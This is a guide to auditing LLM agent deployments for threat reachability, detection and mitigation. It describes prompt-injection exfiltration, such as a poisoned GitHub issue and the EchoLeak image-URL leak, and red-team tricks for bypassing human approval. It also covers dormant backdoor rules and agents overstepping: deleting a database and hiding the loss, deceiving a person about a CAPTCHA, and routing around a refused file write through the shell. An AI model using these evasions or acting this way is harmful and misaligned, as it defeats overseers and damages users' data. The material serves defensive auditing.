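# Auditing LLM agent deployments: which threats are reachable, which are detected, and which mitigations are in place

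## Agents, threats and audits: the background

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by choosing and calling tools, usually over many steps. Programmers use agents to write and run code, and companies use them to search internal documents, answer customers and move records between systems. Because an agent acts on real files, accounts and networks, a mistake or a successful attack can do damage before anyone reads its output. An audit examines one agent deployment in one organisation. The auditor works through a list of threats, or ways the deployment could cause harm, and checks whether each one can happen there, whether anyone would notice, and which protections are actually in place.

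### The parts of a deployed agent

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out actions the model cannot, such as opening a file or sending an email. At each step, the harness assembles the context (everything the model receives as input), looks in the model's output for a tool call, runs the call, and adds the result to the context for the next step.

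Tools are functions such as reading a file, querying a database or running a shell command. Some come with the harness, and others come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. An MCP server is a program, on the same machine or somebody else's, that offers tools with plain-language descriptions. The harness copies those descriptions into the context so that the model can choose among the tools. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and its engineering foundations, points out that this arrangement turns tool integration into a supply-chain problem, because strangers may write and host the tools. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software for 2025 alone.

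Many tool calls run under an account, key or token, whose permissions limit what the call can do. According to *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, agents often use machine accounts, which may lack the session-based oversight that human logins get. Many deployments also have a memory that lasts between sessions, and some have sub-agents, to which the main agent delegates parts of its work. The harness may also pause certain calls until a person approves them.

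### One request, step by step

Chen and colleagues open their review with a scenario that shows these parts at work. A developer installs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own machine. She asks it to summarise the recent issues on a GitHub project (bug reports and requests, which on a public project almost anyone can post) and to update the documentation to match. Suppose that the agent reaches GitHub through an MCP server and keeps a memory. The request then runs like this:

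1. The harness builds the context from the operator's standing instructions, the developer's request, the notes in memory and the tool descriptions. Untrusted content can already enter here, through a description that the server's owner has tampered with or a note that an earlier session left behind.
2. The model proposes a call to fetch the issues. The harness applies whatever rules it has and sends the call to the server with the developer's token. This is the first action to take effect outside the model, and it is harmless.
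3. The issues come back and the harness adds them to the context. Strangers wrote them, so this is the widest opening for untrusted content. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the file that holds the developer's Amazon cloud credentials, send its contents to an outside address, and delete the directory with the project's version history.
4. The model has received the developer's request and the stranger's text in one context, and it proposes the stranger's steps as part of the job. The harness runs them with the developer's own rights. The credentials leave the machine and the history is gone. If the harness requires approval for any of these calls, a person can still refuse at this point.
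5. The agent finishes the documentation, perhaps with help from a sub-agent whose answer goes back into the context as further input, and saves a note to memory. If the hidden text shaped that note, it returns at step 1 of the next session.

Prompt injection happens between steps 3 and 4, when an agent reads content that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. OWASP attributes this weakness to these systems not separating data from instructions.

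An action path is any route by which a model's decision takes effect. Tool calls are the obvious ones, but a shell command can also start a process that opens its own network connection, without another tool call for the harness to check. The theft might not be apparent from the harness's log either. In the scenario, the log contains only a series of tool calls that look legitimate, because coding agents routinely read files and contact servers.

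### Why auditors examine the deployment and not the model alone

If this agent had no shell, credentials file or outgoing network connection, the same model reading the same poisoned issue could at worst write a bad summary. A model that more often resists hidden instructions makes step 4 less likely, but the agent's tools and credentials determine how much harm step 4 can do.

Security engineers have long called part of this problem the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example in which the fault lies almost entirely in the system around the models. A coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent that should have had few rights, and an attacker who can send requests to that agent uses it to make a private repository public. Testing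 either agent's model would not reveal the leak. Permissions that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. OWASP describes an agent that retrieves sensitive data through one permitted tool and then includes it in a response that the wrong person can see.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses, reached a similar view from practice. It lists failures that evaluating the model alone will not reveal, including attack chains that bypass human approval without a single click and agents falsely claiming authority to other agents.

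A benchmark runs a fixed set of tasks or attacks and scores systems so they can be compared, while a red-team exercise looks for attacks that succeed against one system. An audit of a deployment must reach a conclusion about every threat on its list, including threats that nobody has tried to carry out, and test attacks are only one kind of evidence it uses. Published research covers benchmarks and attacks much more than audits. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues classify, 11 are attacks, 12 are defences, 10 are benchmarks and only 3 are audits.

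### Where the list of threats comes from

Auditors do not have to invent the list. Four public catalogues cover agents, and they overlap a good deal.

OWASP's guide (version 1.1, December 2025) describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. They include memory poisoning (planting false or hostile content in what the agent remembers), tool misuse, privilege compromise, and overwhelming the people who approve actions. Each threat has a description, a few short scenarios and general mitigations. To help readers shorten the list quickly, the guide offers six yes-or-no questions about the architecture, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory or interacts with other agents. Each question leads to a group of threats. OWASP counts short-term context as memory, so at least some of the memory threats still apply to an agent with no lasting memory. The guide does not cover ordinary software threats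 and refers readers to other OWASP publications for those.

OWASP (2025) developed a shorter list of priorities, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with more than 100 contributors and published it on 9 December 2025. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) call the entries lived experience and name an incident or exploit for six of the ten. One is EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the victim clicking anything. They name no case for the other four, which include cascading failures and insecure messages between agents. The lack of a named case is no reason to drop these entries from an audit, but the list mixes threats with quite different amounts of evidence.

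MITRE ATLAS is the most detailed of the four. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built it from a threat matrix it drew up in 2020 with Microsoft and 11 other organisations (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). The July 2026 release (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026) groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, from reconnaissance to impact. ATLAS is changing fast, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project phase and a move to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

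Each ATLAS technique has a description, the kinds of system it applies to, and a maturity grade: Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. For poisoned tools, MITRE separates hostile text in a tool's description (Demonstrated), hostile code inside the tool (Realized) and hostile content in the tool's responses (Feasible). An email tool whose code secretly blind-copies every message to an attacker does not need the model to follow a malicious instruction. An auditor who marked "tool poisoning" as mitigated because the deployment had a good filter for injected text would miss this attack.

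Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes began in April 2025 as a largely forward-looking document, based on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. Version 2, of June 2026, draws on twelve months of red-team attacks on deployed agents and adds seven categories:

- compromise of the agent's supply chain, including its plugins and prompt templates
- goal hijacking, where instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent
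- escalation of trust between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a session's context by material planted early on
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of the agent's own capabilities and architecture

Over the year of attacks, the red team exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other weakness. It wore reviewers down with requests, manipulated whether the approval prompt appeared, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Prompt injection through outside content was the most reliable way in, and a single success could plant instructions in memory that the agent carried into later sessions. Contaminated sessions were hard to detect because no single step looked abnormal and most of the systems couldn't analyse behaviour across a whole session. Many of the most damaging attack chains depended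 on details of the agent's tools or internal design, which the attackers often got by asking the agent. Microsoft's post reports these frequencies in words ("very high", "high") and gives no counts. The ratings are a reasonable guide to where an auditor should look first, but they can't be used to estimate how often the same attack would work elsewhere.

### What a catalogue entry leaves to the auditor

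A typical entry is short and general. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* reproduces one from ATLAS, in which an attacker gets the agent to call a tool that can write and hides sensitive data in the call's parameters, for instance in an email, a document or a customer record. To apply this to a real system, the auditor has to find out which of the agent's tools can write and where, what sensitive data the agent can read, whether the logs keep each call's parameters, and whether anything would stop a message to an unknown recipient. The entry cannot supply these facts because they depend on the system. D3FEND is MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, which links attack techniques to the files, traffic and other digital objects they touch. It lists no such objects for this technique yet, and ATLAS technique records have no field for detection.

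Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and advises builders to ask, for each category, whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a playbook for a layer-by-layer method of threat modelling, gives some help in relating catalogue entries to an agent's architecture. It lists key indicators for each of OWASP's first 15 threats, such as shared memory for memory poisoning and service accounts for privilege compromise. The indicators for tool misuse are MCP tools, function calling and API access. Almost every agent has these, so they give an auditor a place to start reading but do little to show whether the threat applies. The playbook also numbers its own threats T16 to T47, and its T16 and T17 are different from OWASP's, so an audit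 report that cites "T16" needs to name the catalogue and the version.

### Attackers, accidents and agents that overstep

Harm from an agent can start with an attacker who plants a prompt injection, poisons a tool or steals a credential. It can also start with an accident, as when an agent mistakes a production database for a test copy. Or the agent can overstep by pursuing its task in ways that its user or operator did not allow. OWASP's examples of overstepping include an agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision, and another that made illegal trades on inside information.

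The catalogues cover the first of these sources much better than the other two. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, and its wording reflects that. MITRE D3FEND's entry *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers adversaries who use an agent's tools to destroy data, but not an agent that deletes the same data by mistake with the same tool and credential. OWASP has a threat for misaligned behaviour, T7, but defines it in two ways. The summary table refers to harmful strategies that arise "without direct malicious input", while the longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection.

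In a well-known incident, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database and then produced misleading results that hid the loss. OWASP's guide classifies the case under supply-chain attacks, although it attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production environments, unsandboxed tools and unvalidated prompts. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the Top 10, classifies it under rogue agents, which his slides define as "compromised or malicious". Neither account mentions an attacker. An auditor who reads the catalogues literally could therefore miss this kind of threat. The simple remedy is to restate each entry without the adversary, which in this case means asking whether the agent can, for any reason, delete data that the organisation needs.

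The source of a threat still matters when the auditor assesses mitigations. A filter for injected text does not prevent accidents, whereas a credential that cannot delete production data limits the damage from all three sources. Refusing a call will often stop an accident, but an attacker can try again with different wording, and an agent intent on finishing its task may look for another action path to the same result.

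## The three questions and how to answer them

An auditor asks three questions about each threat on the list. Can its mechanism, the chain of steps that produces the harm, occur in this deployment? Would anyone see its signal, the observable trace that the mechanism leaves? Which mitigations are in place, rather than only documented or assumed? The method combines threat modelling, reachability analysis, detection testing and control testing, and no single standard defines it under one name.

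Software security teams have long worked through lists of threats one by one. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's product teams six categories of threat under the acronym STRIDE: spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiability (a user can deny an action because nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect, so their definition already covered accidents. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes a later version called "STRIDE per element", in which the team takes each element of a diagram of the product's data flows and asks which of the six threats apply to it. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), the team picks a mitigation for each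 threat that applies and continues until it has covered every element.

Kohnfelder and Garg meant STRIDE for the design phase. But an auditor usually arrives when the agent is already running, and has to check whether the chosen mitigation was built and still works.

### Reachability

A mechanism is reachable when every step of it can occur in the deployment as configured. To check this, the auditor draws the deployment as a graph whose nodes are content sources, the context, the model, memory, tools, credentials, data stores and outside destinations. An arrow runs from one node to another when the first can influence or act on the second. In the earlier OpenClaw example, the arrows run from the GitHub issues through the context and the model to the shell, and from the shell to the credentials file and the internet. That is a complete path from a triggering source to a harmful operation,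 so the theft is reachable. Programs can search large graphs for such paths, but on a small deployment the auditor can trace them by hand.

The source of an attack is any place where an outsider's content or code enters, while the source of an accident or overstepping is the agent's own decision, so that path starts at the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. An auditor who looked only for routes from untrusted content would miss this path.

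Some operations need several conditions to hold at once. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the conditions for data theft as

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

where ∧ means "and". S is access to a secret, T is a trigger that sets off the behaviour, A is the authority to act, E is an outgoing channel, and R is an adversary who can receive the data. If any one is false, the theft fails. In the OpenClaw example, moving the cloud credentials to a place that the agent's account cannot read makes S false for those credentials. An accidental leak needs only S, A and E, since the agent's own mistake replaces the trigger and the wrong recipient need not be an adversary. A deployment that blocked T perfectly would therefore still have a reachable leak.

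The same threat can have very different results in different architectures. Matsuoka considers a dormant rule to delete everything within an agent's reach. The rule is planted in the agent's model, memory or plugins, and a later message activates it. A chat-only model has no tools, so it can produce misleading text but cannot delete anything. An agent confined to a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can touch, can wreck its disposable workspace until someone restores a snapshot. In a fleet of agents with shared memory, messaging and credentials, every route to mass deletion is open. A hardened fleet, with signed software, controlled memory writes and protected backups, blocks each route at two or more points.

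### What "unreachable" has to mean

An auditor should call a threat unreachable only if they name the step that cannot occur. Software suppliers already do something similar with VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a format for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a product. *VEX one page summary*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains that the format exists because a flaw in a component often cannot be exploited in the finished product. A supplier assigns one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out five justifications for "not affected", which the right-hand column below adapts to agents.

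| Justification | CISA's example | Counterpart in an agent deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | A product with no Java code cannot have the flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library | There are no sub-agents, so nobody can forge messages between them |
| Vulnerable code not present | The flaw arrived in a later version than the one in the product | The email server is connected, but this version has no tool for sending |
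| Vulnerable code not in the execution path | An old library comes with the product, but nothing calls it | The harness does not offer the delete tool to the model, and no shell can call it directly |
| Adversary cannot control the vulnerable code | A fixed value replaces the user's input | A backup tool always writes to one fixed folder, whatever the context contains |
| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in firewall blocks the port, and the user cannot change it | A proxy outside the agent's machine refuses unknown destinations |

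Two of these need extra care with agents. The justification about adversary control does not rule out accidents or overstepping, because an agent could still overwrite the backup folder by mistake. For inline mitigations, CISA requires protection that the attacker cannot subvert and the user cannot configure or disable. An agent running with its user's rights may be able to change whatever the user can, so a setting in the user's own configuration file does not qualify.

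A separate answer, "unreachable only because of one setting", covers threats that would become reachable if that setting changed. According to Matsuoka, OpenClaw's documentation states that its sandbox is off by default and that switching it on materially limits access to files and processes. A developer who has switched it on may have blocked access to her credentials, but a reinstall or a colleague could switch it off again. The auditor therefore records the setting, its current value and who can change it.

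VEX statuses, like audit answers, are assertions that the reader may accept or reject. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) specifies that each status applies to one version of one product. An audit answer should likewise carry a date and a configuration, because a connector that can only read today may gain a write action in its next update. CISA has archived the justification guide, but its five reasons are still useful prompts for auditors.

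Some barriers fit under either reachability or mitigation. A workable rule is to count a barrier under reachability if it removes an attack step for every input, as a missing credential does, and under mitigation if it requires a judgment on each case, as a filter or human approver does. Both kinds of barrier need the same quality of evidence.

A reachable threat can be a finding even if nothing has gone wrong. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an agent system that checks the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Its tools ran under service accounts with far more permissions than any single case required. Auditors recorded this as a control failure although nobody had abused a tool.

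OpenAI uses three related terms to describe whole deployments. The "reachable surface" is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place, and the "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. These measures help an organisation decide which deployment to audit first, but it still needs an answer for each threat. It will also underestimate the blast radius if it counts controls that are not actually in place.

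### Signal

The auditor rates the detection of each threat on four levels. "Emitted" means some component produces a trace of the threat. "Collected" means the organisation stores the trace where investigators can search it and connect it to a task. "Alerted on" means a rule or a reviewer distinguishes the trace from routine traffic. "Acted on" means a person or an automatic response then stops or limits the harm. Each level depends on the one before it, so the auditor records the highest level for which there is evidence.

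In the credential theft, the harness logs the shell command, but the upload may appear only in operating system or network logs. A security team that collects only harness logs would then have a record of the command but not of the upload. Even if the team collects both, somebody still has to notice the upload.

Guda and colleagues report two failures on this scale. In the first, the credit system logged tool calls, but nobody could match the logs to applicants. The team fixed this by adding a case identifier to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. In the second, the compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for some applicants, but the agent kept applying the old policy while the new one awaited human sign-off. The pipeline's design called for a record of the policy version behind every decision, but internal auditors found the problem rather than the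 system's monitoring. Neither failure involved an attacker, so a detector that looked only for attacks would probably have missed both.

"Acted on" also depends on timing. An upload can finish in seconds, so an alert that someone reads the next morning may help with recovery but does not prevent the leak. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps, because a token already issued to another service may stay valid after the task ends, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. An auditor should ask for a demonstration of both steps before recording a threat as "acted on".

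A missing signal can itself be a weakness. Kohnfelder and Garg give undetected attempts to break into an account as an example of repudiability, and they name the lack of failed-logon records as the vulnerability.

### Mitigation

A mitigation also has four levels. Suppose that the organisation relies on human approval of shell commands:

- At "documented", a policy or a vendor's manual describes the approval step. Without evidence from this deployment, it is an assumed mitigation.
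- At "configured", the auditor has seen that the approval setting is switched on.
- At "on the path", the auditor has confirmed that the step covers every route to the harmful operation, including commands from sub-agents and scripts. Only now is it a deployed mitigation.
- At "tested", someone has tried the harmful operation and recorded the result. If the control stopped it, the mitigation is effective against that threat.

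Organisations can easily assume that a mitigation is on the path of every tool call because it has been configured. Guda and colleagues prove that their system can check from the records whether each credit decision followed the rules, provided that every tool call goes through one gate. A direct call to an outside service, or a script that runs separately, bypasses the gate, so the proof no longer holds. The system may then mark a case as complete even though its execution broke a rule, because the extra call is missing from the records. They call this the dominant practical failure mode.

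Instructions in the prompt have a related weakness. "Never deploy to production" may be present in every session, but it works only if the model follows it. The instruction provides no enforcement point, meaning a place where a control can inspect the action and allow or refuse it. OpenAI considers instructions alone a weak defence and recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. If a coding agent follows hidden text in a repository and tries to disable a security test, a rule in the repository can still block the change.

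Financial auditors have long assessed a control's design separately from its operation. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, an auditor tests design effectiveness by asking whether the control would prevent or detect material errors and fraud if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. The auditor then tests operating effectiveness by checking whether the control works as designed. An approval step that covers tool calls but not scripts has a design fault, even if people review each request carefully. If the step covers everything but tired reviewers approve every request, it fails in operation. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction between whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome.

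The PCAOB also ranks types of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching the control operate, inspecting documents and performing the control again. It does not accept asking people as enough on its own. In an agent audit, an engineer's assurance that approvals are turned on is the weakest evidence, and sending a forbidden command to see whether the harness stops it is the strongest.

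Under PCAOB's standard, a financial control can count as effective despite occasional deviations, because the aim is reasonable assurance about a company's accounts. The analogy with finance is limited here because an attacker who can retry will look for those deviations. The auditor of an agent should therefore record how often a control failed in testing, as well as whether it passed.

### Why "unknown" is a gap

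Sometimes the auditor cannot get an answer, perhaps because a vendor runs the harness and won't share its logs. Leaving the entry blank or marking it as not applicable would favour the least documented deployments, since an organisation that kept no records would get fewer findings than one that kept good ones.

It is better to record "unknown" as a gap, and government assessors already do something close to this. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) allows two results for each requirement, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and the second can also mean that the assessor could not obtain enough information. Guda and colleagues' system instead marks a case "incomplete" when evidence is missing and "failed" when the records have a break or a violation is proven, and sends both to a human. A separate label for missing evidence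 is worth copying because collecting the evidence may take much less work than building a new control.

This rule can produce a long list of findings, especially in a first audit. PCAOB's principle that riskier controls need more evidence helps auditors order them, so that an unknown about an irreversible payment comes before an unknown about a draft document. The wording of the questions also matters. Schneider's conference slides, *Every Component Passed Review*, include a checklist that treats any answer but "yes" as a gap, yet "yes" is the bad answer when the checklist asks whether unvalidated tool output can write to persistent memory.

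### What assumed layers do to the numbers

Organisations often defend an agent with several partial controls and expect each to catch what the others miss. Suppose an injection filter, a human approver and a network monitor that blocks suspicious uploads each stop 90% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of harmful attempts, or 1 in 1,000, get past all three.

Now suppose the network monitor exists only in the design document. The two remaining layers let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 10 in 1,000. Suppose also that the filter and the approver miss the same cases, because text plausible enough to pass the filter also looks plausible to a person. The approver then catches nothing that the filter missed, so 100 in 1,000 get through. The organisation believes its defences are a hundred times better than they are, with a factor of ten due to the missing monitor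 and another factor of ten due to the filter and approver missing the same cases.

Real layers usually fall in between. If the approver catches half of what the filter misses, 50 in 1,000 get through. Schneider's slides give illustrative catch rates of about 85% for an injection classifier and 70% for a guardrail that keeps the agent to its goal. If their failures are independent, the two together let through 0.15 × 0.30, or 45 in 1,000. If the guardrail misses everything the classifier misses, 150 get through.

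Schneider's slides recommend assigning such rates to the steps of an attack and recalculating as controls are turned on and off. Matsuoka declines to multiply probabilities, arguing that the available studies use incompatible scales and environments. Matsuoka's caution seems right for an audit unless someone has measured the layers together on the same attempts. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows why it is worth checking whether each layer is present and whether the layers fail on the same cases.

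### Combining the answers

The table below shows what to conclude from the answers. "Assumed" includes a mitigation that is switched on but that the auditor has not traced to the path. "Below acted on" means any level of signal lower than "acted on", including no signal.

| Reachability | Mitigation | Signal | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable, with a named missing step | Not needed | Not needed | No finding. Check the missing step again when the deployment changes. |
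| Unreachable only because of one setting | The setting itself | Any | Finding if the user or the agent can change the setting, or if nobody would notice a change. |
| Reachable | Effective | Acted on | No finding. Record the remaining risk and the date of the next test. |
| Reachable | Effective | Below acted on | Finding: mitigated but unseen. Add an alert and a response. |
| Reachable | Deployed but untested | Acted on | Finding: test the mitigation. |
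| Reachable | Deployed but untested | Below acted on | Finding: test the mitigation and add an alert, since a failure could go unnoticed. |
| Reachable | Assumed, absent or failed its test | Acted on | Serious finding: the organisation depends on its response alone, which cannot undo a leak. |
| Reachable | Assumed, absent or failed its test | Below acted on | Most serious finding: the harm can happen without anyone knowing. |
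| Unknown | Any | Any | Finding: evidence missing. Treat the threat as reachable until someone shows otherwise. |

The row for one setting follows CISA's test for inline mitigations. The auditor can accept a sandbox setting if an administrator outside the agent's reach controls it and any change raises an alert. If the setting is in a file that the agent can edit, the agent could turn off the sandbox by mistake or because the sandbox was blocking its task.

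Threats in the "mitigated but unseen" row are still a concern even though the control has passed its test, because no one would notice if it stopped working or if an attacker kept trying. Suppose a control stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An alert on the first few blocked attempts could let someone intervene before one succeeds.

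The table does not show how much harm each threat would cause. That can differ enormously between two threats with the same answers, so the auditor still has to rank the findings by severity.

### Attacks that cross several entries

An auditor who goes through threats one at a time can approve every part of a system and still miss an attack that runs through all of them. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* describes this problem in office networks. An attacker who takes over a shared server can collect its users' passwords. Some of those users administer other machines, where the attacker finds the passwords of people who control the company's most valuable system. A list of machines and their protections does not include that route.

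*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) applies the objection to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Each part of the system looks fine when reviewed alone: the mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval system filters what it fetches, only authorised users can reach the model, and the tools are on an approved list. In the attack, each part still works as its designers intended. When the user asks for a summary of recent messages, Copilot retrieves the attacker's email, follows its hidden instructions, and puts private text into the web address of an image. The user's browser then sends the text out by trying to load that image.

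The precedents for the three questions share this weakness to different degrees. CISA's VEX guide excludes chained attacks that involve future or unknown risks. Kohnfelder and Garg recognised attacks with several steps, and the PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether minor deficiencies combine into a material weakness, but neither gives a procedure for finding these chains.

The auditor should keep the catalogue but trace paths through a graph of the deployment instead of checking entries in isolation. The auditor starts from a harmful operation, such as sending data outside, and works backwards to every source that could lead to it. For each link on the path, the auditor records which catalogue entries apply and whether the link also appears on another path. The auditor can then use the catalogue to check coverage, because an entry that appears on no path is either unreachable or a sign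 that the graph is incomplete.

Shared links are also the best places for controls. Matsuoka works this out for the dormant rule, which can spread through a fleet of agents in three ways:

- The rule is already in widely distributed software, and a later broadcast activates it.
- The rule enters shared memory after release, and a later broadcast activates it.
- One infected agent passes it to others.

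Blocking the broadcasts closes the routes that depend on them, but agents can still infect each other. The defender must therefore either block both broadcasts and infection, or secure the software, the shared memory and the messages between agents. Matsuoka calls such a combination a minimal cut set because it closes every route and every member is needed. But all three routes also need an agent with the authority to delete, so a single reliable authorisation check on deletions, placed outside the model, closes them all.

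Recording shared links also prevents double counting. If the same approval step is the mitigation for five threats, the organisation has one control, and one failure exposes it to all five. That control should reach the tested level before the auditor relies on it for any of them, and it needs a test on each path. In his slides, Schneider proposes a single list of permitted network destinations as a shared control for three attack scenarios, including EchoLeak. But his diagram of an attack through MCP tools includes an "EchoLeak style" route that the list would not block, because it hides data in a web address at a destination already on the list.

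An auditor who walks the paths on the graph may still miss some chains, and a path on the graph is not evidence that anyone has used it. Matsuoka found published evidence for the individual mechanisms behind the dormant-rule attack, but no public case of the whole sequence in the evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. An auditor who finds such a path should report it as "reachable" and keep "observed" for cases where logs or an incident show that the complete sequence took place.

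## What documents and surveys can show

An audit usually starts with the vendor's documentation, published designs and research, and the organisation's reports about its own controls. These statements are easy to collect and cover far more threats than an auditor has time to test. But a statement alone supports only "documented", the lowest of the four levels for mitigations. The control it describes may also be only a request to the model.

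### Rules that software enforces and rules the model has to follow

Coding agents now do much of the work of an operating system. They manage files, start processes, load extensions and save their state between sessions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, asked whether they also have an operating system's protections. (Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs. The title refers to harnesses that run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority.) They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems and looked for the counterpart of each in agent research from 2022 to 2026 and in the documentation of five agents, with the source code where it was open. Three of the five are the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The comparison uses five verdicts:

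| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works much as it does in an operating system, so existing defences carry over | Reading files | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another path avoids | A limit in the file tool that a shell command avoids | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart in the documentation or literature | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
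| Mutated | Exists but behaves differently | An audit log that the agent can rewrite | 14 |
| Novel | No equivalent in an operating system | Tokens, a computing resource that is also money | 9 |

The first four counts already add up to 116, since a novel item has no textbook mechanism to match.

The distinction between "isomorphic" and "degraded" is the most useful one for an auditor. Li and colleagues make it using three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access to a resource. Nothing should be able to bypass the monitor, the programs it governs should not be able to alter it, and it should be simple enough to verify. A system prompt instruction such as "stay in this directory" fails all three because the model may not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do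 with it. A sandbox imposed by the host machine meets all three. Hooks, which intercept a tool call before it runs, meet the first two and part of the third.

A product page can call all of these "guardrails", so the auditor has to ask, for each one, what would block the action if the model ignored the rule. If nothing would, the mitigation is an instruction, and agents have acted against such instructions in some real incidents. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system appears protected.

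### How far reading can be trusted

Of the 116 verdicts, 84 rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. They tested another 25 by experiment, which gives a rare check on how well such analysis predicts behaviour. The tests ran the three command-line agents in isolated containers, all using the same model. In some runs the model chose its own actions. In others a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, to test what the harness would block regardless of what a model did.

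Sixteen verdicts matched the analysis, seven needed a more precise description and two changed. The documents had been misleading in both directions:

- From the documentation, limits on where an agent can write files had looked like instructions in the prompt. In fact Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in its most permissive mode. A shell command could still write there. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused.
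- The analysis had assumed that resuming a saved session restores its permissions. It does not, but all three agents loaded a forged entry in the saved transcript as if the user had written it.
- The two changed verdicts went from "missing" to "degraded". The agents did have identifiers for running tasks and labels for messages between agents, but neither was reliable. Claude Code's tool for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running.

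An auditor who read that Claude Code can stop tasks and recorded a working stop control would have missed that the control did not work when it was needed.

Li and colleagues calculate that "missing" would remain the verdict for at least half of the list even if experiments overturned the untested verdicts as often as the tested ones. They chose the 25 cases they tested largely because documentation could not settle them, so the untested verdicts may be more reliable than this rate suggests, but nobody has checked. The experiments also cover only one model and one version of each product.

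The 65 missing mechanisms do not amount to 65 audit findings, because the comparison covers only protections inside the agent and does not account for a sandbox around it. In the OpenClaw example, a container with no cloud credentials and no outgoing connection would make the theft unreachable even if the agent lacked nearly every mechanism on the list.

The textbook checklist also revealed a threat that the researchers did not find in any existing classification of agent attacks. Agents receive the date as text, so a false date could make an expired certificate look valid or end a freeze on software releases early. Reading the documents suggested that any text could do this, but it took tests to show that the source of the text mattered. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock, but they accepted a false time returned by a tool in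 all 15 runs.

### Threats with no published defence

Gaps in the research literature help show which vendor claims deserve the most suspicion, because a vendor cannot install a defence that nobody has designed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells. The seven rows are parts of an agent system: the model, its planning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the supply chain of plugins and packages, and governance. The four columns give the delay between planting an attack and the harm: none, later in the same session, in a future session, or over a period not tied to sessions, as when a trigger lies dormant in the model's weights or an agent's behaviour drifts over months.

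Chu then placed 15 classes of defence on the same grid. Seven cells had none, and Chu counts documented attacks in three of the seven:

- dormant or drifting attacks through tools, with two papers
- dormant or drifting attacks between cooperating agents, with one
- supply-chain attacks that carry over into later sessions, with one

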